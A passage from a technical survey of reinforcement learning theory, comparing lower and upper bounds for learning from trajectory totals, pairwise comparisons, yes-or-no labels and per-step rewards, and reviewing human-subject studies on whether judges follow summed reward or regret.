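With independent noise at each step, learning the chain takes H³/ε² episodes from totals and H²/ε² from per-step rewards. The per-step benchmark of SAH³/ε² is higher because it is for the worst task, where the learner also has to learn difficult transitions. With one state per step and two actions, this benchmark is 2H³/ε², so the extra episodes that totals need on the chain don't raise the worst-case rate. Totals can therefore match the per-step rate on the hardest tasks and still need more episodes on others.

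With pass-or-fail labels, the chain requires on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, which is above the benchmark. Learning online would help little, even though the learner could choose its own actions, because every trajectory on the chain already gives as much information about each step as any trajectory can. Ito and colleagues allow labels this noisy in their online algorithm, and their worst-case bound for known transitions, converted to the unit-step scale, is also of order H⁴/ε² on this chain. The difference from the benchmark comes mainly from different assumptions about how noisy a trajectory's total is.

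### Lower bounds for comparisons

Ren and Xie's lower bound applies to learning from total rewards. Their result for comparisons is only an upper bound, so it does not show that learning from comparisons requires H⁴/ε² samples. The table shows that it takes far fewer on the chain with γ = 1.

With a small change, the proof for totals also works for comparisons, though this calculation isn't in the paper either. Near-identical tasks now produce nearly the same choice probabilities, and the information in n answers is at most nγ²Δ²H/4. Choosing Δ so that this bound equals H/32 gives an expected loss of at least H/(181γ√n) for any learner on a long enough chain, provided n is large enough to keep Δ below 1. Any learner therefore needs at least on the order of H²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, for any γ.

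If γ shrinks like 1/H, this lower bound is H⁴/ε², which has the same power of H as the upper bound for OPAC with separate weights on its two losses. If γ stays fixed, the lower bound from the chain is only H²/ε², while the upper bound contains exp(γH). A task with known rewards and difficult transitions requires the same amount of data whatever the feedback, which raises the worst-case lower bound from H² to H³. This is still far below the exponential in the upper bound.

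The chain can't close this gap because its returns are nearly tied. At H = 100 and ε = 1, the worst Δ is 0.044, and two random runs typically differ by 0.3, which is near the steepest part of the logistic curve. A proof that the exponential is necessary would need pairs whose returns differ greatly. Du and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use such pairs to prove exponential lower bounds for thumbs-up labels, but those bounds apply to comparisons only if one side of every pair is a fixed run with return zero. Neither Ren and Xie nor Jia and colleagues prove an exponential lower bound for random pairs from a single data policy. In that setting, close pairs between good runs may be enough to avoid the exponential.

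### When adding two rewards hides the answer

The extra data needed to learn from trajectory totals grows as a power of H on the chain. In their 2025 paper on outcome-based learning, Chen and colleagues prove that learning from totals can require exponentially more data than learning from per-step rewards, even with only two steps and known transitions. In their task, the growth is exponential in the number of reward features d.

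At step one, the learner picks a direction a from a list of N directions, each a vector of length 1 with d coordinates. One of them, v, is a hidden target. The inner product a · v measures how close the learner's choice is to the target. It is 1 if a = v, and the list is spread out enough that it is at most 2/3 otherwise. The state at step two is simply the direction the learner picked, and the action there makes no difference. The average rewards are

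step one: ⅓ [1 + a · v + max(0, a · v − ⅔)]

step two: ⅓ [1 − a · v]

The first reward rises as the learner gets closer to the target, and the second falls by the same amount. When the two rewards are added, the a · v terms cancel:

total: ⅔ + ⅓ max(0, a · v − ⅔)

| Closeness a · v | Reward at step one | Reward at step two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
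| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 1 (the target) | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

With per-step feedback, the learner can estimate v by linear regression, because the reward at step two is a noisy measurement of a · v, which is linear in the d unknown coordinates of v. The learner can combine measurements in different directions, even if it has never tried v itself. About d²/ε² episodes are enough.

When the learner sees only totals, every wrong direction has the same average total, whether it nearly matches the target or points the opposite way. A failed attempt therefore rules out only the direction tried, and the learner has to go through the list one direction at a time. The list can contain N = 1.5^(d/2) directions, which is about 58 at d = 20 and about 640 million at d = 100. Chen and colleagues conclude that any algorithm that gets within 0.1 of the best return at least three quarters of the time,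 whatever the target, needs a number of episodes that grows like exp(cd) for some constant c.

The terms that cancel are an example of potential-based shaping. The reward at step one adds the potential of the state it leads to, a · v/3, and the reward at step two subtracts it. Totals can't reveal shaping, which did no harm in most of the examples so far. Here, only the shaping term indicates where the target is, so a learner that can't observe it has to search without guidance.

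The theorem is about total rewards, but learning from comparisons is hard for the same reason. If neither run hits the target, both return ⅔ on average, and the judge is equally likely to prefer either one, however sensitive the judge is. Each question therefore tests at most two directions. At d = 100, the learner would need hundreds of millions of questions.

### Why this fits the polynomial upper bound

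The same paper proves that C_cov·dH³/ε² episodes are enough to learn from totals on the unit-return scale. This is consistent with the lower bound because the coverability C_cov is exponential in d here. For each of the N directions, some policy picks it with certainty at step one, while the best single distribution over the directions gives each one a probability of only 1/N. The ratio between these probabilities is N, so the upper bound also grows exponentially with d.

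The upper bound is polynomial in how much of the state-action space the policies can cover, while the efficient per-step method relies on the reward having only d unknown coordinates. Having few unknown coordinates no longer helps once the rewards are summed. The tabular bounds don't help either, because they grow with the number of actions, which is N in this task.

The problem would not arise if the rewards were exactly linear, because the d√(HK) regret bound that Liu and colleagues prove for totals would apply. In Chen and colleagues' task, the first reward has one bend, at a · v = ⅔. Each reward is still close enough to linear for standard per-step methods to work. But the linear parts cancel in the total, leaving only the part beyond the bend, which is zero everywhere except at the target.

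The example also depends on the cancellation being nearly exact. Suppose the second reward cancelled only 90% of the a · v term. The total would then still rise as the learner got closer to the target, with a tenth of the slope of the step-two reward. A regression on totals would need about a hundred times as many episodes as one on the step-two rewards, which is a large increase but not exponential in d. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee that totals are as good as per-step rewards whenever the reward has a simple form. It doesn't show that such cancellations are common. Ren and Xie prove another exponential bound, in the horizon, for tasks where a run counts only if no step fails, but the objective in those tasks is not a sum.

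### Rewards that change between episodes

So far the average rewards have stayed the same from one episode to the next. In the setting of Lancewicki and Mansour, an adversary may choose new losses for every episode, where a loss is a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. The learner sees the trajectory and the total loss, and its regret is relative to the best single policy in hindsight. With known transitions, the best possible regret on the unit-step scale, up to logarithmic factors, is

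H²√(SAK) with totals, and H√(SAK) with per-step losses.

Dividing by K shows that reaching an average regret of ε takes H⁴SA/ε² episodes with totals, compared with H²SA/ε² with per-step losses. At H = 100, learning from totals takes ten thousand times as many episodes.

The chain suggests a possible source of the extra factor, though this is a sketch and not Lancewicki and Mansour's proof. An adversary can raise or lower all the losses in an episode by the same random amount. This shifts every policy's loss equally, so it doesn't affect the regret. But a constant-size adjustment at each step changes the total loss by order H, which hides the small differences between actions, as a pass-or-fail label does. Noise drawn independently at each step changes the total less, because much of it cancels.

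To match the lower bound, Lancewicki and Mansour assign credit with a quantity they call the U-function. U_h(s, a) is the average total loss of runs that take action a in state s at step h. The usual Q-function counts only the loss from step h onward, which the learner can't observe. The two differ by the average loss before step h, which depends on s but not on the action chosen there:

U_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, a) + (average earlier loss of runs that reach s at step h)

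Within each state, U therefore ranks the actions in the same order as Q. The learner can estimate U_h(s, a) from totals alone. If a run visits the pair, the estimate is the run's total loss divided by the probability of visiting the pair, and otherwise it is zero. Adding a small constant to the denominator keeps rare visits from producing huge estimates.

Their regret bound has a second term of order H³√K, so it matches the lower bound only when SA is at least H². With H = 100 and two actions, this requires at least 5,000 states. The authors expect most practical tasks to have many more states than steps.

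With unknown transitions, it is less clear whether regret against an adversary is higher when the learner sees totals than when it sees per-step losses. Lancewicki and Mansour prove an upper bound of H³S√(AK) for totals. The best upper bound they report for per-step losses is H²S√(AK), which is still above the H²√(SAK) lower bound for totals, so these results leave the question open.

### Totals without the visited states

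In all of these settings, the learner sees every state and action in a run, even if it gets only one number for the whole run. Zhuo and colleagues study a learner that picks a policy and sees only its total reward, without the states or actions.

A combination-lock problem shows why learning is so much harder when the learner sees only the final reward. Suppose that at each of H steps, one of A moves keeps a shirt in good condition and the others ruin it permanently, and the learner earns a reward only if the shirt is undamaged at the end. If the learner can see the shirt's condition after each move, it can find the right moves one at a time, with at most A attempts per step. With A = 2 and H = 20, that is at most 40 attempts. If the condition is hidden, every wrong sequence gives the same result, so the learner may have to try up to 2²⁰ sequences, about a million.

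Zhuo and colleagues prove that, in some tasks with only two possible states per step, the regret over T episodes is at least of order A^(H/2)√T on the unit-return scale. A problem with A^H unrelated options, as in the lock, has the same rate. With only one state per step, hiding the states would make no difference, because the learner would know the whole trajectory from the actions it chose.

Their algorithm has regret of roughly (Ak)^H √T, where k is the number of states per step. It works backwards from the last step, trying the remaining actions in each state and removing those that lead to clearly worse totals. Treating every policy as a separate option would give regret of about A^(Hk/2)√T. With two actions, the algorithm's bound is smaller only if there are more than eight states per step, but with many states it is far smaller.

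The exponential dependence on H can disappear if the states have a natural order that limits how they change. One example is a seller with up to k items who receives H offers in turn and decides which to accept, so the number of unsold items never increases. For such tasks, Zhuo and colleagues prove a regret bound of roughly (HA)^k √T, which is exponential in the number of items but polynomial in the number of offers. They also prove that some exponential dependence on k is unavoidable. In their experiments on this kind of selling problem, their algorithm performed about as well as a standard method that sees every state and every reward.

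### The lower bounds side by side

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The rows for the chain and for changing losses use the unit-step scale, and the others use the unit-return scale.

| Condition | Feedback | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline chain, labels anywhere between 0 and H | Total | H⁴/ε² trajectories | Ren and Xie |
| Same chain, independent noise at each step | Total | H³/ε² trajectories, against H²/ε² with per-step rewards | Calculation above |
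| Same chain | Comparisons | H²/(γ²ε²) comparisons | Calculation above |
| Two steps, known transitions, nearly linear rewards with d features | Total | exp(cd) episodes for a fixed accuracy, against d²/ε² with per-step rewards | Chen and colleagues |
| Losses change between episodes, known transitions | Total | Regret H²√(SAK), against H√(SAK) with per-step losses | Lancewicki and Mansour |
| Visited states hidden, two states per step | Total | Regret A^(H/2)√T | Zhuo and colleagues |

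## Judgements that do not follow summed reward

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume that the judge responds to the sum of the per-step rewards. But some tasks have goals that aren't sums, and people may judge runs by something else even when the goal is a sum.

### When every step has to succeed

A shirt might count as folded only if all H folds are right. Each step then earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the outcome is the product of these rewards. Ren and Xie prove that learning offline from such outcomes can require on the order of 2^H trajectories, even with deterministic transitions and a state-action coverage coefficient C_sa of at most 2.

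On the earlier chain with two actions per step, a run whose actions are chosen by coin toss matches the hidden sequence of right actions with probability about one in a million when H = 20. Every other run is labelled 0, whether it contains one mistake or twenty, so a failure rules out just one sequence. Ren and Xie's bound implies that any learner with fewer than about 262,000 runs falls at least 1/8 short of the best return of 1 on some task of this kind.

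With per-step feedback, a single run would reveal the whole sequence. Exact sums would reveal it after a few dozen runs, because they show how many steps were right. Comparisons by a judge who cares only about complete success are no better than the labels, since nearly every pair consists of two failures and the judge chooses between them at random.

The result depends on data that almost never contain a success. If the data policy picked the right action 95% of the time, 36% of runs would succeed at H = 20, and one success would be enough to find the best policy. C_sa for the best policy would fall only from 2 to 1.05, but the trajectory coverage coefficient would fall from about a million to 2.8. State-action coverage is not enough for products, although it was enough for sums.

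### Information lost in the label and in planning

Ren and Xie use two coefficients to describe when other ways of combining rewards remain learnable. The first is the reward process coefficient, mentioned earlier for sums. For two candidate reward functions r and r′, let R(τ; r) be the outcome of run τ computed from r. With averages taken over the data,

κ_σ = max over r, r′ of [Σ_h average of (r_h − r′_h)²] / [average of (R(τ; r) − R(τ; r′))²]

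κ_σ is unrelated to the κ that measures how flat the judge's choice curve gets. A large κ_σ means that very different per-step rewards can produce nearly the same labels. If two hidden sequences on the chain with coin-toss data differ at every step, the numerator of κ_σ is H, but the outcomes differ on only two of the 2^H possible runs. κ_σ is therefore at least H × 2^(H−1), or about 10 million at H = 20.

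The Bellman inverse coefficient, χ_σ, concerns backward planning. It has the same numerator as κ_σ, but its denominator sums the squared differences between the step values that r and r′ produce when combined with the same predicted value for the next state. For sums, χ_σ is 1 because the next state's value cancels. For products, the reward is multiplied by the chance of completing the remaining steps. If that chance is 0.1, changing a reward from 0 to 1 changes the step's value by 0.1, and χ_σ can reach 100. If the chance shrinks by a constant factor with every remaining step, χ_σ can grow exponentially with H.

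An extended version of OPAC, their pessimistic offline algorithm, needs on the order of

V_max⁴L² [κ_σH²C_sa(π*) + χ_σH⁴] / ε²

trajectories, where V_max is the largest possible outcome and L limits how sharply the outcome can change with one reward. Learning therefore stays polynomial in H if V_max, L and both coefficients do. The theorem also requires that the learner can compute the outcome backwards one step at a time, and that each step multiplies the future value by a number between 0 and 1 and then adds something. Products have this form, but the largest reward in a run does not.

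A "game over" rule, under which nothing counts after the first reward of zero or less, fails the theorem's smoothness condition. The total it gives can also fail to show that a disaster occurred. For example, over ten steps, the rewards 1, 1, −1 followed by any others total 1, as do ten rewards of 0.1.

A large coefficient doesn't mean that a task is hard. κ_σ depends on the worst pair of candidates, even if neither resembles the truth, so it remains enormous for the 95% data policy. Ren and Xie also give an example with infinite κ_σ, in which the outcome is the largest reward in a run and the last step always earns the maximum of 1. The labels contain no information about earlier rewards, but every policy the data cover earns 1, so the learner loses nothing by not knowing those rewards.

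### One yes or no per episode

Chatterji and colleagues study a learner that receives one yes or no after each episode and tries to maximize the number of yeses. They assume that the probability of a yes is 1/[1 + exp(−w · φ(τ))], where φ(τ) is a vector of d known features of the whole trajectory τ and w is an unknown weight vector. As in Dueling RL, the features need not be sums of per-step terms. The probability of a yes changes gradually with the features, so failures are informative, unlike on the all-success chain.

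The best policy may need to remember what happened earlier, even if each feature is a sum over steps. Suppose luck in the early steps leaves the score w · φ at +3 or −3 with equal probability, and the robot then reaches the same state either way. It can finish safely, which leaves the score unchanged, or gamble, which adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability.

| Score so far | Chance of a yes after a safe finish | Chance of a yes after a gamble |
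|---|---|---|
| +3 | 95.3% | 86.2% |
| −3 | 4.7% | 13.8% |

A robot that remembers its score plays safe when it is ahead and gambles when it is behind, and it earns a yes 54.5% of the time. A robot that looks only at the current state earns a yes 50% of the time, whatever it does. The robot needs memory because its goal is to earn a yes. If the goal were the highest average score, playing safe and gambling would be equally good.

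Over N episodes, the regret of their algorithm is of order

[H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd)(d³ + B^(3/2))] √N

plus a term that doesn't grow with N. Here κ is again the inverse of the smallest slope of the logistic curve, and B limits the length of w when the features have length at most 1. An episode can lose at most one yes, so this corresponds to the unit-return scale. When there are at least as many states as steps, the part of the bound that comes from learning the transitions requires about H²S²A/ε² episodes. That is HS times the HSA/ε² implied by the per-step rate they cite.

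The last term also depends on H through d, which is SAH when there is one feature for every state, action and step. This term alone then requires about κ(SAH)⁷/ε² episodes. For 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, (SAH)⁷ is about 10¹⁶, and κ can grow exponentially with B. Finding the policy to run in each episode may also be computationally hard. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient version for features that add up over steps, under an extra assumption about exploration, but its regret grows somewhat faster with N.

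In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) replace the yes-or-no judgement with a score on several levels. The best policy may still need memory, and they report regret of order √N when the transitions are known. However, their bound divides by the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that, as they define it, always has an eigenvalue of zero, because adding the same vector to the weights of every level changes no probability. Fixing the weights of one level at zero would be a natural repair.

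### What people respond to

Knox and colleagues tested the summed-reward assumption on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The task was to drive a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Most moves cost money, reaching the destination paid $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50. Participants learned these rewards, drove the van themselves, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers were left with 1,812 answers from 50 people.

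Their alternative is that people judge a segment by its *regret*, meaning how much return its decisions gave up compared with the best possible ones. (In this sense, regret describes a single segment rather than a whole learning process.) When transitions are deterministic,

regret = V*(start) − [summed reward + V*(end)]

where V* is the best return obtainable from a position. A judge of this kind cares about where a segment leads as well as what it earns.

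Knox and colleagues measured each model's average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer. The loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57%. Neither model predicts single answers well, partly because every answer of "no preference" gives any model a loss of at least 0.69. Stronger evidence comes from pairs whose summed rewards differed by the same amount, where people still tended to prefer the segment that left the van better placed, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

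With about 18 to 90 answers, fitting the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than fitting the summed-reward model did, though both always led to it with 180 or more. But the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

### Blaming the wrong step

In a simplified version of the delivery task, every move subtracts 1 from the return, entering a coin's square adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50. The coins stay in place. The van starts on a coin's square five moves from the goal, with no other coins on the way, so the best possible return is 45.

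| Segment | Rewards | Summed reward | V* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves towards the goal | −1, −1 | −2 | 47 | 0 |
| One move away, then back onto the coin | −1, 0 | −1 | 45 | 1 |

A judge who compares summed rewards with γ = 1 prefers the second segment 73% of the time, and a judge who compares regret prefers the first 73% of the time.

Now suppose the judge responds to regret, but the learner assumes summed reward and fits one value for a plain move and one for a move onto a coin. The segments have one plain move in common, so the comparison depends only on the difference between the two values. The learner values a plain move at 1 more than a coin move, when it is worth 1 less. The mistake in the second segment was its first step, away from the goal, but the learner assigns the lower value to the step that collected the coin. When choosing between two equally short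 routes, it will take the one without coins.

Given enough other comparisons, a reward model with a separate value for every position and move could put the penalty on the right step. It would then learn the optimal advantage function. As explained earlier, this is a valid reward when all runs have the same length, but here run lengths vary because a run ends when the van reaches the goal.

### Whole runs, clips and luck

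When transitions are deterministic, the two models agree on complete trajectories that start from the same state. No reward remains to be earned at the end, and both trajectories have the same starting value, so only their summed rewards differ. Knox and colleagues' findings therefore cast more doubt on comparisons of clips than on comparisons of whole trajectories. This weakens the case for short clips, which keep comparisons on the steep part of the logistic curve but may lead people to consider what happens afterward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses full trajectories for this reason and accepts that credit assignment becomes harder.

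Regret excludes luck in random transitions. In the shirt example, the same policy produced run A (return 2.6) and run B (return 1.6). If its decisions were the best available, both runs have zero regret, and a judge who responds to regret picks each run half the time. A judge could instead respond to the *change in expected return*, which is the summed reward plus the value of the final state minus the value of the first. This measure includes luck, and it ranks complete runs from the same start by summed reward. The two measures give the same answers in deterministic tasks, so Knox and colleagues' data cannot show which one people follow.

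Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a grid with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. They tried to steer people's answers by changing the wording of the question, with about ten people per version. Asking which path reflected better decision-making was meant to favour the regret model, and asking which path people would prefer to start with was meant to favour the model based on change in expected return. Neither wording moved answers significantly towards its intended model, and the second moved them significantly towards regret. It is therefore still unclear whether people discount luck when they compare long runs.

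The same researchers had more success in deterministic tasks. In groups of about 40 people, displaying each segment's summed reward or regret shifted answers towards the displayed quantity. Training people to judge by either quantity also worked in the task where they trained. In a new task, only the training in summed reward had a significant effect on people's answers, but untrained people still followed the regret model more closely than the trained people followed summed reward.

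Closer agreement with a model did not always produce better rewards. In the original task, people trained to judge by summed reward did so more consistently than untrained people, but the rewards learned from their answers led to near-optimal driving less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguities that summed-reward comparisons leave in the reward.

The regret model also makes the strong assumption that the judge knows how the best policy would continue. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a judge who only needs to understand how the policy being evaluated would continue. All the human evidence described here comes from small grid worlds whose rewards the researchers had taught to the participants, so it may not carry over to tasks where people must decide for themselves what is good.

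### Judges who deviate within a budget

Shi and colleagues limit how far judges' answers may stray from those of an ideal judge, without specifying what the judges respond to. In each of K episodes, M judges compare the learner's run with a run of a fixed reference policy. For each judge, the differences between the actual and ideal choice probabilities may add up to at most ω (omega) over the K episodes. Regret here means lost probability of beating the reference.

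With known transitions and d trajectory features, their algorithm has regret of order d√(K/M) + dω. The lower bound is of order √(K/M) or ω, whichever is larger. An example shows why regret of order ω is unavoidable. Suppose one of two actions beats the reference with probability ½ + ω/K and the other with probability ½. Judges who toss a coin every time stay within the budget and reveal nothing about which action is better, so the learner has to guess and loses about ω/2 on average.

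Ignoring the deviations can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues show that a standard optimistic learner, which treats all answers as unbiased, can have regret of order ω√K. With 10,000 episodes, four judges and ω = 50, both √(K/M) and ω are 50, but ω√K is 5,000. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons it is still very uncertain about, which limits the effect of biased answers. It needs an upper bound on ω in advance, and its guarantee no longer holds if that bound is too low.

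When the transitions are unknown and have d_P features, the regret bound becomes

d√(K/M) + ω(d + Hd_P) + Hd_P^(3/2)√K

Extra judges reduce only the first term, because they all judge the same runs and so add no information about the transitions. The budget is now multiplied by H, but the lower bound doesn't show that this is necessary. A fuller version of the lower bound has √(dHK/M) as its first term. Shi and colleagues prove this for a single step and cite standard constructions for the factor of √H.

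The budget allows for occasional or shrinking errors, but not for a judge who consistently follows a different rule. In the coin example, a judge who responds to regret deviates from the summed-reward model by 0.46 on every comparison of those two segments. If such pairs keep appearing, ω grows in proportion to K and the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful.

Long trajectories make it harder to stay within the budget, because small errors accumulate. Suppose a judge with γ = 1 overrates every step of one run by 0.01. If the two runs are otherwise tied, the chance of preferring the overrated one rises from 50% to 52.5% when the runs have 10 steps, and to 73% when they have 100. The judge's error per step therefore has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/H to stay within the same budget.

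Random slips cause a different problem when the reference is weak. If a judge with γ = 1 gives the wrong answer at random 1% of the time, a learner that doesn't allow for slips will estimate a gap of about 4.6 whether the true gap is 10 or 20. The earlier calculation that 2.2 million comparisons can measure a gap of 10 to within 0.1 assumes no slips.
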